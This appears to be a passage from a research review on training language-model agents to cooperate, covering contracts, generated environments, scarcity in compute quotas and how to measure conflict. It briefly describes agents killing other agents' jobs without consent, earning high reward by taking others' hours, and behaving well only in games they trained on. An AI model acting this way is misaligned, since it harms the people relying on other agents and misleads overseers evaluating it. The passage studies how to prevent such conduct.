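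Contracts also increase cooperation among language models that nobody has trained to use them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7 without any mechanism to support cooperation, 59 when the same players met repeatedly, 70 with a mediator that could play on their behalf and 80 with contracts. When partners changed each round, records of past behaviour raised the score to only 32, or 23 with more detailed records.

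The researchers then simulated a population in which higher-scoring models spread. Cooperation almost vanished unless the simulation included repeated play, mediation or contracts, which raised it to 99 or more. Training also strengthens whatever behavior earns more reward, so this result is some reason to change the rules of an environment instead of relying on agents to have good habits from the start.

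The form of a contract affects whether it helps agents cooperate. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of language models that needed each other's coloured chips to cross a board. Both players finished in 61 per cent of games without contracts, 79 per cent with contracts that software could execute and 46 per cent with contracts in ordinary language. Models with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer further trades, often on the grounds that the contract already covered them. On boards where only one player needed help, executable contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's, so a strong agent may have little incentive to sign.

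### Generating many environments

A developer can't build thousands of coding environments by hand, but software can vary the quota, the deadlines and the number of agents automatically. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) automatically generated kitchens for Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together for a shared reward. Their generator can produce about $10^{17}$ different kitchens. They trained each agent with a copy of itself across many kitchens, then tested it with unfamiliar partners and kitchens.

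Agents that had trained in one kitchen scored zero in all 100 new ones, even when they had trained with varied partners. Agents trained in generated kitchens did far better, and people who played with them rated them highly. However, the best single-kitchen agent scored higher in the kitchen it had trained in.

Further training in a single kitchen made the generalist agents better in that kitchen but worse in new ones. If the same applies to conflict, a developer who trains agents on many quotas and then trains them only on one fixed quota for the final weeks could undo some of the benefit.

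The two cooks share every reward, so neither can gain by attacking the other. The result shows that skill at working together can transfer, but restraint might not, and aggression might transfer just as well. Jha and colleagues say it is unclear whether similar training could produce a machine able to harm people it has never met.

The generator should probably vary partners and environments together, because a partner's strengths can depend on the environment. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing both at once in two-player zero-sum games. In the coding team, an aggressive partner matters much more at 12 hours than at 24, so a generator that varied partners and environments separately might seldom produce the most useful combinations.

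Language models can also run the generator. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a model analyzes how agents failed in one round of a path-finding task and adjusts the settings for the next. A generator like this would need a record of attacks as well as failures, because a successful takeover looks like good performance when the only data is which tasks the agents completed.

### Would agents raised in plenty be naive?

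Training agents only where resources are plentiful may avoid teaching them to fight over scarce ones, but deployed agents will still meet shortages. An agent that has only known 24-hour quotas has had no practice dividing a 12-hour one, and might launch jobs until the quota runs out. Like a scarcity-trained agent in its first resource-rich field, it would face conditions it hadn't trained for.

It may also be easy to exploit. In Territory, agents that had not trained against aggressive bots earned about a tenth as much when placed among them as agents that had trained against them. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated when nothing supported cooperation. It scored worst in that setting and disappeared when the researchers simulated selection.

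*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) raises the related objection that training agents on a shared reward removes the tension that makes cooperation difficult. Agents learn to coordinate, but they never learn to cooperate when defecting would benefit them individually. Likewise, an agent can't learn to leave some of the quota for others if it always has as much as it wants.

This is a good argument against training only in abundance, but it doesn't justify a fixed shortage in which agents can attack without penalty. Agents need practice at sharing, trading and protecting their work, and a developer can provide it while leaving attackers no better off. For example, agents could learn to save their progress often, so that a killed job loses little. Training against a few fixed aggressive partners would give them practice at defence, although agents in Territory learned to benefit from such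 partners as well as survive them.

For most coding teams, controlled exposure to scarcity therefore looks better than removing it. The developer could start with ample quotas, because Brown and Young found that agents kept favouring features of their first goal. The developer could then add short quotas, always visible and with a penalty for unconsented kills, while keeping some ample ones until training ends. Some partners should be passive, so that the agents also learn not to rob those that can't retaliate. Nobody has tested this sequence. If the deployed system will always enforce each agent's share, exposure to scarcity is less useful and training in plenty may be good enough.

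### Measuring conflict outside training

Developers can't tell from the reward whether a design worked, because an agent can earn a high score by taking others' hours. They should record how often an agent kills another's job without consent when it has the chance, and how much the victim loses. Recording refusals to share would also help.

Agents should be tested in unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that most tests of agents trained by reinforcement learning use tasks similar to the training tasks. For the coding team, the tests should include quotas that never appeared in training, unfamiliar partners and a task such as code review, where computer time isn't at stake. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses a simple version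 of this approach, training agents on five games and testing them on a sixth.

Software can also help write the tests. *Fig* (2026) describes a system that takes a description of a behaviour and builds games in which language models have a chance to show it. A developer could ask for games in which one agent can finish its task by destroying another's work. Some of these games have to be kept out of training permanently, because agents that have trained on a game may have learned to behave well only in that game.
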